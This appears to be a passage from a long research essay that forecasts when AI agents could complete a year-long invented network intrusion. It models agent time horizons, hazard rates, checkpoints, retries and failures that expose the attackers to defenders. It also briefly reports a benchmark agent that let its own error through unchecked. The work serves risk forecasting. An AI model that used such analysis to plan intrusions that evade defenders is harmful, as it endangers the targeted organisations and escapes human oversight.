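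A team's time also limits how long the longest unsplittable piece can be. If a team finishes a job in 250 working hours, no part of the job needed one person for more than 250 hours, and the longest piece may be much shorter. This limit is less certain when a team works very closely together. Five people who talk all day may share an understanding of the job that none of them could write down, and AI agents that communicate only through files might not be able to replace them. Ngo's scale covers such groups with the term "(t,n)-AGI", which means an AI that beats any n people working together for time t.

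If Cunningham is right, the usual horizon should start to grow faster than exponentially once tasks are long enough for teams to help. Suppose again that a team would need 250 hours for the 2,000-hour intrusion. At the current pace, agents would reach 250 hours in nine or ten months. Over those months, the usual horizon would rise from 40 hours to 2,000, doubling about every seven weeks.

Cotra thought in March 2026 that this acceleration should begin "about now", and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is well short of that. It is close to the 43 to 54 hours that Cotra calculated for the end of 2026 by extrapolating the trends of 2024 and 2025. The doubling time has also hardly changed, from about 3.5 months in 2025 to 3.6 in the latest figures.

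This counts against Cotra's forecast more than against the idea behind it. METR chooses tasks that are hard to divide, so a team would save little time on them, and an agent good at dividing work would gain little too. Redwood Research thinks growth is already faster than exponential on software tasks that are easy to check, where agents can keep finding and fixing their own mistakes.

### A week of test tasks and a week of work

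A chain of week-long pieces needs agents that can do a week of real work, but METR's figure is for a week of test tasks. According to the LessWrong essay that compared METR's tasks to work trials, a week of real work requires a horizon of perhaps several months.

Redwood Research thinks the gap is smaller, with horizons on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Completing a real 40-hour week of work would then require a measured horizon of 80 to 120 hours, which is four to six months away at the current pace. If the essay's "several months" means three, or 500 hours, the wait is about 13 months. Neither figure comes from defended networks, where the gap could be larger.

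The gap is partly about the quality of the work. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Code that works but is badly organised can pass a single test, but in a chain another agent has to build on it, so faults that no test caught can make every later piece harder. A one-week horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't quite measure the ability that the chain argument needs.

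The essay's writer thinks that work inside AI companies may be unusually easy to divide into short tasks, because few projects there last much more than a year and most of them probably take less than six months. If so, chaining short tasks together might speed up AI research before it makes long intrusions possible.

### What the count does to the date

The table shows how long it would take for agents to have a 50% chance of completing the longest piece that can't be split, starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026.

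| Longest unsplittable piece | Basis | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (one week) | The commenter's less likely guess | Already reached | Already reached |
| 80 hours (two weeks) | Cotra's example | 4 months (March 2027) | 7 months (June 2027) |
| 167 hours (one month) | The commenter's main guess | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| 334 hours (two months) | Cotra's guess for planning a six-month project | 11 months (October 2027) | 21 months (September 2028) |
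| 2,000 hours (one year) | The whole step as one task | 20 months (summer 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |

Someone who thinks the longest piece is a month expects the danger earlier than someone who counts the whole year as one task, by about 13 months with the faster doubling time and 25 months with the slower one. How forecasters count the step therefore matters more if progress is slower.

AI may not have reached a one-week horizon yet. If the current estimate of 40 hours is too high by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible, the true horizon is 17 hours, and a one-week horizon is still four to eight months away, depending on the doubling time.

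The commenter also specified *reliable* one-month horizons, while the table uses horizons at a 50% success rate. If "reliable" means an 80% success rate, the 50% horizon has to be four to six months, based on the ratio between the two horizons in METR's 2025 study. At the faster pace, this adds seven to nine months and moves the commenter's main guess from mid-2027 to early 2028 or spring 2028. That is only four to six months before the date for the whole step counted as a single task.

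Even that accounts for reliability on only one piece. The dates don't reflect the reliability needed to finish a whole chain, and an agent with a 50% chance of completing each of fifty pieces in a row will almost certainly fail at least one.

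## How errors add up across a chain, with and without checkpoints

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each 40-hour piece of the invented intrusion and gets one attempt at each. Its chance of completing all fifty pieces is about one in a quadrillion. If it can test every piece and repeat the ones that fail, it could finish the step about 95% of the time. But if the tests miss one failed piece in ten, its chance falls below 1%.

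### A constant rate of failure

The simplest assumption is that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every hour of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve does. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by one horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves over each half-life. For a task of T hours and an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours:

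chance of success = 2^(−T/h)

An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success at 40 hours, 25% at 80 hours and 12.5% at 120 hours. Its risk of failing in any given hour is 1.7%. At 2,000 hours, its chance of success is 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion.

Ord uses this model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

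In this model, cutting the work into pieces doesn't change the overall chance of success. It is 2^−50 for fifty 40-hour pieces with a 50% chance each, and also for 2,000 one-hour pieces with a 98.3% chance each. Multiplying the chances adds their exponents, which are proportional to the lengths of the pieces, and the lengths always total 2,000 hours. Counting the step as one task or fifty therefore makes no difference unless something happens between the pieces, such as a checkpoint.

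The model is only a baseline. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. Chen, Wang and Qu's *The Horizon Gap* (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks and found no general, empirically validated theory of why performance gets worse.

### Why METR's curve gives 4%

METR's fitted curve gives the same step a much higher chance, between 2 and 5% depending on β. In the notation used here, the curve is

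chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes (relayed in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong), less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon equals 4^(−1/β), so β is about 0.8. With T/h at 50, the chance of completing the intrusion as a single task is then about 4%.

The two formulas agree at 40 hours but differ by a factor of almost 50 trillion at 2,000 hours, because METR's curve is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. An agent with a 50% chance on every 40-hour task has a 40-hour horizon, and so does an agent that always completes half of those tasks and never completes the rest. The first agent will almost certainly fail at a task fifty times as long, but the second might succeed if the task is of a kind that is easy for it.

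Ord mentions this effect in a footnote, and Zhao makes it precise. If β is 1 or less, METR's curve is exactly what we would see if each task had its own constant hazard rate and the rates varied between tasks. If β equals 1, the rates follow an exponential distribution whose average, for this agent, is one failure per 40 hours. The agent will almost certainly fail a 2,000-hour task with a rate near that average. But about 2% of tasks have a rate below one failure per 2,000 hours, and these account for most of the successes at that length.

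So the 4% is roughly the chance that the whole intrusion is easy for this agent. That figure depends on the difficulty staying much the same from the first week to the last. If the difficulty of each of the fifty pieces is unrelated to that of the others, the chance of completing them all in one attempt each is 2^−50 again. A real intrusion is probably somewhere in between, since an agent that writes software well but judges people badly would find some weeks easy and others very hard. We can't tell from the curve where in that range it falls, because the same curve could appear even if the risk rose during every task, as Zhao also proves.

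### Retrying with a reliable test

Now add a checkpoint after each piece, with a test that is always right. A failure costs only the hours spent on that attempt, because the agent can return to the last saved result and try again. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt at a piece has even odds of success, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds, and the chance of completing all fifty pieces is about 95%. With seven attempts per piece, the overall chance falls to 68%, with six to 46%, and with three to about 0.1%.

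Retrying failed pieces doesn't take much extra labour. If each attempt has an even chance of success, the agent needs two attempts per piece on average, so the step takes about 4,000 hours of work instead of 2,000. With a 20-hour horizon, it would need four attempts per piece on average, or about 8,000 hours.

More frequent checkpoints waste less work, but testing takes time too. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao) gives a formula for the best interval between tests. When tests are short and errors rare, the interval grows with the square root of the ratio of test time to error rate. If each test takes four hours, the best interval for the 40-hour agent is about 13 hours by this formula. The step would then take about 3,300 hours including the tests, compared with 4,400 if the agent tested its work once every 40 hours.

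They also tried checkpoints on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of sixteen arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, so they predicted that it would complete 45% of the chains without checks, and it completed 51 out of 100. When a program tested the result every four steps and sent the model back after an error, it completed 99 out of 100, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. Even here, the error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

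### When a checkpoint accepts bad work

Tests of real work are rarely perfect. Let f be the rate of false acceptance, meaning the chance that a checkpoint accepts an attempt that is in fact wrong. The agent keeps trying until the checkpoint accepts something, so each attempt can end in three ways:

- With probability p, the attempt is right and the agent moves on.
- With probability (1 − p)f, it is wrong but the checkpoint accepts it.
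- With probability (1 − p)(1 − f), it is wrong and the checkpoint rejects it, which puts the agent back where it started.

Let q be the chance that the accepted result is right. A rejected attempt leaves that chance unchanged, so

q = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)q

and solving for q gives

q = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

At even odds this simplifies to 1/(1 + f). With a false acceptance rate of 1%, each accepted piece is right 99% of the time, and all fifty are right about 61% of the time. With a rate of 10%, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.9%. The agent has at least a 50% chance of getting the whole step right only if the rate is 1.4% or lower.

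The requirement is so strict because the checkpoints have to catch every wrong attempt. If each attempt is equally likely to be right or wrong, the agent makes one wrong attempt per piece on average, or about fifty over the whole step. Rejecting some good work does less harm. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general formula that allows for such rejections, and rejecting one good piece in ten lowers the 61% only to about 58%.

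Better tests can make up for a weaker agent. The odds that an accepted piece is right equal the odds that a single attempt is right, divided by the false acceptance rate, f. If f is 1%, an agent that is right half the time reaches odds of 100 to 1. If f is 10%, the agent would have to be right 91% of the time to do as well. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that requires a horizon of about 290 hours instead of 40. For this step, cutting f tenfold therefore helps about as much as ten months of progress in agents at the current pace.

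Testing each piece twice can reduce the amount of bad work that gets through. If two tests each accept 10% of bad work and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad work passes both. But if the same model does the work and runs both tests, it may overlook the same fault every time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that approval rules count independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

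Extra attempts can't make up for poor testing. *RoboVerify* (2026), a study of AI agents that help robots recover from failed actions, models a system that makes several attempts and then picks one. More attempts make it likelier that at least one is good, but the system still has to recognise it. If it recognises a good attempt 95% of the time, even unlimited attempts give only a 95% chance of getting each piece right and an 8% chance of getting fifty pieces right in a row.

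An agent can also notice a mistake and still let it through. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a bill with the wrong date. It spotted the error and tried to fix it, but moved on without checking that the fix had worked, and the wrong date remained at the end. This counts as a false acceptance in the formula.

Checking can also damage good work. In the model of step-by-step checking in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a false alarm may lead an agent to "fix" something that was right. Suppose a check raises a false alarm on 5% of good pieces, and one in five of the resulting corrections breaks the piece. That spoils 1% of good pieces, so the chance of spoiling none of fifty is about 61%, the same as with a 1% false acceptance rate.

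These figures assume that a single accepted error ruins the whole step. That may be too pessimistic, because a later piece may reveal the fault in time for the agent to repair it. However, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake.

### When a failed attempt ends the operation

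Some failures are final however quickly the agent notices them. If a clumsy login alerts the company's security staff and they shut the attackers out, there is no saved position to return to. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole operation, and suppose that the tests are perfect. Each attempt now succeeds with probability p, ends everything with probability (1 − p)d, or leaves the agent free to try again. This is the same calculation as before with d in place of f, so the chance of eventually completing a piece is

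q = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If one failed attempt in a hundred exposes the attackers, they have a 61% chance of completing all fifty pieces. If one in ten does, they have less than a 1% chance.

When both problems occur, a failed attempt is harmless only if the checkpoint catches it and the operation survives it. If the two risks are independent, the chance that a failed attempt does lasting harm is

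g = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − d)

which is close to f + d when both are small. With 1% for each, the chance of completing the step is 37%.

The table shows the chance of completing all fifty pieces with as many attempts as needed. The outer columns show this chance if the true horizon is shorter or longer than 40 hours by a factor of 2.3, the possible error that ErnestScribbler calculated. These columns are based on a constant hazard rate, which gives the agent a 20% chance of success on each attempt with the shorter horizon and a 74% chance with the longer one.

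| Failed attempts that do lasting harm (g) | 17-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon | 92-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 1% | 15% | 61% | 84% |
| 2% | 2% | 37% | 70% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 9% | 42% |
| 10% | Almost 0 | 0.9% | 18% |

An error of this size in the horizon moved the forecast date by only about four months when the step was counted as one task. For a chain, the same error can turn a likely success into a likely failure. If 1% of failed attempts do lasting harm, the chance of completing the step ranges from 15% to 84%.

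The formula also connects the two ways of counting. If every failed attempt does lasting harm, g is 1 and q equals p, so the step is as hard as a single 2,000-hour task with a constant hazard rate. If no failure does lasting harm, g is 0 and the agent will finish eventually. In this model, a forecaster who counts the step as one task assumes that mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone. A forecaster who counts it as fifty tasks assumes that nearly all mistakes can be caught and repaired.

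False acceptances and fatal failures call for different remedies. An agent can reduce false acceptances by spending more time on tests. It has less control over fatal failures, which depend on what the defenders can see. Cutting the work more finely helps only a little. With 40-hour pieces, the agent fails about fifty times on the way through the step. With ten-hour pieces it fails about 38 times, and however small the pieces are, it still fails about 35 times. As the pieces shrink, the chance of surviving all these failures approaches

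2^(−dT/h)

which is the constant-hazard formula with a horizon of h/d instead of h. If one failure in ten is fatal, perfect and constant checking turns the 40-hour horizon into the equivalent of 400 hours, and the chance of completing the intrusion is still only 3%. For even odds, no more than one failure in fifty can be fatal.

Retrying can cause harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which half or more of naive retries repeated an action that had already taken effect, and other work in which agents restored from a saved state made the same payment again. Restoring a saved state returns the agent to an earlier point in its work but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. An intruder who repeats a login gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

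### Pieces the agent never completes

The calculations so far assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. METR's results suggest that this is often untrue. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third averages 50%, GPT-5's overall success rate on these tasks is still 50%, the same as if it had a 50% chance on every task.

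An agent is far less likely to finish a chain if there are kinds of piece it can never complete, even when its average success rate is the same. If each of the fifty pieces has a one-in-three chance of being such a kind, the chance that none of them is that kind is (2/3)^50, or less than two in a billion. When every piece had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts per piece and perfect tests gave a 95% chance of finishing the chain.

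The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, which found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

Clustered failures raise the chance of completing the step as a single task from practically nothing to about 4%, because some long tasks are easy throughout. But they make retries much less useful when the step is a chain of short tasks, because the agent keeps failing in the same places.

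"Never" may be too strong, since METR runs each agent only six times per task. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all six about half the time, but 44 attempts would give it a 99% chance of at least one success. More attempts would therefore complete some of the pieces that seem impossible, but they also give the tests more chances to accept a wrong result. With a 1% false acceptance rate, an accepted piece is right 92% of the time if the agent has a 10% chance per attempt, compared with 99% if it has a 50% chance. If a piece really is impossible for the agent and it keeps trying until the checkpoint accepts something, the accepted result will be wrong, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop and change the plan.

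One possible change is to divide the piece again. This works if the agent was failing because the piece was too long, but not if 38 of the 40 hours are easy and the other two require something the agent can't do.

The agent could also look for another way to do the piece. Suppose each piece has four possible routes, and each route has an independent one-in-three chance of being impossible. The chance that all four are impossible is 1 in 81, and the chance that all fifty pieces have at least one workable route is about 54%. But alternative routes often require the same skills, so they are unlikely to fail independently. For example, an agent that can't judge whether one employee is suspicious will have the same trouble with the next.

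### The reliability needed without retries

If the agent gets only one attempt at each of fifty pieces, it needs a 98.6% chance of success on each to have an even chance of completing the whole step, because the chances multiply. With a 95% chance on each piece, its chance of completing them all is 60% for ten pieces, 54% for twelve and 8% for fifty.

With a constant hazard rate, an agent needs a 2,000-hour horizon to complete 98.6% of 40-hour pieces, the same horizon it would need if the step were one task. On METR's curve with β at 0.8, the same success rate would require a horizon of about 8,300 hours, because a few of the pieces would be unusually hard even for an agent with a long horizon. At the current pace, agents would reach that horizon in 28 months, in early 2029, later than the date if the step counts as one task. Counting a step as many pieces makes it look easier only if the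 agent can recover from failures.

Today's agents are probably very far from this reliability. On Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so the agent with a 40-hour horizon could do 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability. On METR's curve, it could do only eight-minute tasks, approximately. Real work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google found for work inside their own companies with METR-style estimates for the same models, which Naam inferred from another index of AI capability. The METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, a much larger gap than the two- or threefold one Redwood Research estimated for internal tasks at AI companies.

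METR can't check these figures yet. Thomas Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons even at 95% reliability, and the fitted curve is too inflexible to supply the missing estimates. In the note for METR, Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with mistakes in the instructions or scoring of far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

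Having one person do each of 300 40-hour tasks once would take 12,000 hours, or six working years. Fithian notes that METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would raise the total to 24 working years for a single range of task lengths.

METR's January 2026 collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each one would complete all 31 about one time in five. A perfect score could therefore come from an agent with only an 8% chance of completing fifty such tasks in a row.

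## What experiments show about failure in long tasks

With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 25% chance of completing 80 hours of work. That chance is the same whether the agent does the work in one session (a continuous run in which it keeps its earlier work in view) or passes its results to a fresh session halfway through.

Even without checkpoints, splitting a long step into separate sessions hurts if the hourly risk of failure falls during a session and helps if it rises. With the decline that Toby Ord now considers typical of AI agents, a single long session would succeed 35% of the time, and a fresh start would lose the benefit of the lower risk. If the hourly risk instead grows with the square root of the time elapsed, the single session would succeed only 14% of the time.

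### The evidence for a falling risk

Ord proposed the constant hazard rate in 2025 as a starting assumption and did not formally test it against METR's curve. The human results already fit it poorly. People who attempted METR's tasks had about a 50% chance of success on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would have given them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their actual chance was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes. The data may also have mixed people of different ability, with the strongest accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

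In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for describing risks that change over time. In the notation used here, the curve is

chance of success = 2^(−(T/h)^κ)

The number κ (kappa) sets the curve's shape. When κ is 1, the curve follows Ord's formula, which has a constant hourly risk. When κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and when κ is above 1, it rises.

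Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Each time the amount of work completed doubles, the hourly risk of failure falls by about a quarter if κ is 0.6 and by about a third if it is 0.37. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI agents keep making random errors throughout. More capable models had a lower risk overall, but their risk did not fall any faster.

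The following month, Ord accepted this conclusion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. The better fit alone would not have been convincing, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

If the invented intrusion is treated as a single task, its estimated chance of success depends heavily on the choice of curve. The chance is one in a quadrillion with a constant hazard rate, about one in 1,400 with a κ of 0.6, 4% on METR's own curve, and 5% with the human κ of 0.37.

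METR's data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better on seven. The curves differ mainly on very short and very long tasks, where there is little data. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling risk

Hamilton warned that length and difficulty are confounded in METR's data. Zhao proved in November 2026 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, so the curve can never show that the risk of failure falls within a task.

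A small example shows why. Suppose an agent attempts tasks of one to four hours, and half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent risk in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
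| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The agent has failed most of the hard tasks by the fourth hour, so its successes come increasingly from easy ones. Easy tasks make up 64% of the successes at one hour and 91% at four. This shift makes the hourly risk appear to fall by almost half when it is estimated from the overall success rates alone.

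The apparent risk can fall even if the true risk rises on every task. For example, if the hourly risk climbs from 5% to 8% on easy tasks and from 50% to 65% on hard ones, the apparent risk still drops from 27.5% in the first hour to 13.6% in the fourth.

Zhao's proof covers all curves of the kinds that METR and Hamilton fitted. If tasks vary enough in difficulty, a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with a true κ of 0.6 or any higher value, including values above 1. Zhao also simulated an agent whose risk was constant within each task but varied between tasks. Fitting a Weibull curve to the results gave a κ of 0.53, which looks like risk falling steeply during a task.

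In Zhao's model, the slope of METR's curve, β, sets a minimum for the true shape. A β above 1 would therefore mean that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, but a β below 1 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises. Zhao's estimates of β were above 1 for 15 of 32 models on METR's original tasks but for only one of 20 on the newer collection, so most current measurements leave all three possibilities open.

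There is good evidence that METR's tasks vary this much. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that tasks of the same length differ so widely in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for a task drawn at random. Correcting for this changes forecast dates by at most about a year, because it lowers every model's horizon by a similar factor.

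### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate the task's difficulty from bad luck. As the last section described, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with the 60% expected if runs were independent. Some of this clustering remained even after Nguyen and Fithian accounted for how hard each task is for AI models in general, so part of it comes from how well a task suits a particular model.

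Agents are still far from consistent. Researchers at Princeton found that every model they tested solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order.

Repeated runs can also show whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. In the table above, an agent that attempts the same two-hour task twice succeeds both times in 36% of cases, the same as its success rate on four-hour tasks. The two rates are equal whenever each task has a constant hazard rate, whatever the mixture of tasks. If the risk rises within each task, two short runs are more likely to both succeed than one long run is to succeed. In the version of the example with rising risks, the figures are 42% for two short runs and 40% for one long run.

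Zhao applied this test to METR's newer data. For the median model, two runs of the same task both succeeded about as often as one run of a task 1.6 times as long. A constant hazard rate would give a factor of two and a falling rate would give more, so the data point to a rising rate. None of Zhao's main analyses clearly showed a falling rate. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao describes, reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

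The evidence for a rise is fragile, though. The rise was statistically clear for nine of the ten leading models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated.

Zhao also relays a result from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated that requiring an agent to succeed on all four runs of a task shrinks its horizon by a factor of 2.3 on METR's original tasks and 2.4 on the newer ones. The horizon would not shrink at all if the agent either always or never solved a given task, and it would shrink by a factor of four if the hazard rate were constant.

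An agent with a 40-hour horizon would therefore have a four-run horizon of about 17 hours. Completing four different 17-hour pieces in a chain is harder than completing the same 17-hour task four times. On METR's curve, the agent has a 67% chance of completing a single 17-hour task, so it would complete all four pieces only 20% of the time if their difficulties were unrelated. The real figure probably lies between 20% and 50%, depending on how alike the pieces are.

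### The same steps inside a longer task

All of these conclusions about risk within a task also depend on the assumption that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because each task has only one length. The results would look the same whether longer tasks are harder from the start or become riskier along the way.

The choice of how many tasks to count also depends heavily on this assumption. A forecaster who treats the intrusion as fifty week-long pieces uses an agent's success on separate one-week tasks to predict how it will do on one week of a year's work.

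Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step it had to multiply its last result by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. The first 24 steps of each 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain, so Zhao could compare a model's accuracy on the same steps in chains of different lengths. Each experiment used 100 chains with eight runs at each length, and Zhao fixed the design and the main analyses in advance.

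In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had only those steps, and in 573 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. In two more experiments with new chains and varied settings, accuracy fell by 9.5 to 14 percentage points. The fourth experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

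At the settings its developers recommend, Qwen3-8B did equally well on the first few steps of the 24-step and 48-step versions of the task. Its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the 24-step version and 13.4% in the 48-step version.

Zhao found that Qwen3-8B lost accuracy mainly because the lists it was given were longer, not because it had to produce more answers. In one experiment, Zhao gave the model the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, though they added only 144 tokens, the short units of text that a model reads. Asking for all 48 results lowered it by another 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the fall, and asking for more results also had a clear effect.

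An agent in the fortieth week of an intrusion would have far more than 144 extra tokens in its context, including old plans, logs and notes on machines that no longer matter. If the effect carries over, the agent's success on separate week-long tasks overstates how well it would do the same work late in a single session. But these were small models doing arithmetic, and nobody has run the same comparison on a leading model doing a week of agentic work.

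When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its failure rate fell back to the level of a short task. This is the best direct evidence for counting long work as a chain of short tasks. However, it depended on a starting number that was certain to be right, which only a good checkpoint could provide in real work.

The experiments also gave direct evidence that risk rises within a single run. If the risk had been constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, it was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that. The risk was therefore much higher in the second half of a long run than in the first for at least some of the chains. This comparison doesn't need the assumption about equal difficulty, because both halves belong to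 the same run.

Reliable retries would make the loss of accuracy much less serious. Suppose an agent completes each of fifty pieces 87% of the time, and its checkpoints accept 1% of bad work. By the formula in the last section, it has a 93% chance of getting all fifty right. If working in one long session lowers its success on each piece to 72%, that chance falls only to 82%. With one attempt per piece, the agent would almost certainly fail at either rate, but it would be about 13,000 times less likely to succeed at 72% than at 87%.

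### Old mistakes and extra work in view

In a long session, an agent's earlier mistakes also stay in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether these mistakes cause new ones. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached, then named one word after another and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error.

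Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. They measured each model's accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it did.

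This effect disappeared in models that reason at length before they answer. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Leading agents now also reason at length before they answer, so old mistakes probably harm them less than they harmed the 2025 models without reasoning.

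Here too, deleting the earlier turns helped models without reasoning more than telling them to check their own answers, which did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning models have a different weakness when they do several jobs in one session. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts and put several of them into one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so a mistake on one could not cause a mistake on the next. Accuracy still fell on all but two sets of questions, both of which needed little reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points on hard science questions when it answered ten at once.

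A loss of that size would be serious in a chain without retries. An agent that solved every piece when given it alone, but only 93% of them in a shared session, would complete fifty in a row less than 3% of the time. In another test, Li and colleagues grouped science questions into random sets of six, without selecting ones that Claude Opus 5 reliably solved, and the model's accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%.

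The models reasoned less about each question when they were given more questions at once. In the open models, where Li and colleagues could measure this, reasoning per question fell roughly with the square root of the number of questions. With ten questions, each got about 30% of the reasoning it would have had alone. The models still answered easy questions correctly, but they often failed those that had needed the most reasoning. They were not running out of space, since most responses used less than a quarter of the text that the model could handle.

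Each model tended to fail on the same questions whatever they were grouped with, but those questions differed from model to model. For a chain of varied work, this suggests giving the hardest pieces their own sessions and trying another model on a piece that keeps failing. In an intrusion, the hardest pieces might be judgments about what the defenders have noticed, which would suffer most if the agent handled them among routine jobs. Li and colleagues likewise recommend that agents hand demanding steps to other agents that start fresh, though they did not test this on long agentic tasks.

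On Zhao's arithmetic chains, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell on the longer task even though it wrote more text per step, 195 tokens instead of 144, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain that drop. Both experiments show that a piece of work can become harder when it shares a session with other work, but the causes were probably different.

Chen and colleagues surveyed research on long tasks and found that the software around the model often limits how much an agent can complete, and that the same model can finish longer tasks with better software. A forecast based on an agent's results in one set-up may therefore underestimate what it could do with a better way of starting fresh sessions.

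### Where long runs go wrong

Records of real runs show that agents often fail for reasons other than having too much in their context, the problem that fresh sessions would help with most. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks, and used a language model to classify the failures. On a test set of 40 runs, its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

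As tasks got longer, bad planning and lost information became the main causes of failure. In one typical planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished copying the data. A fresh session with good notes might keep an agent from forgetting a constraint, but it wouldn't fix a bad plan.

How many steps agents could manage also varied greatly between fields. Simulated robots could fail after a handful of steps, while web agents handled tasks of similar length well. A chain that includes several kinds of work may therefore need much shorter pieces for some kinds than for others.

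*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of systems of several cooperating agents. Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Half of these mistakes came within the first 18% of the run. The median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. If the same proportions held for the invented intrusion, the fatal mistake would typically happen around the ninth week of fifty, and the failure would become visible about eight months later.

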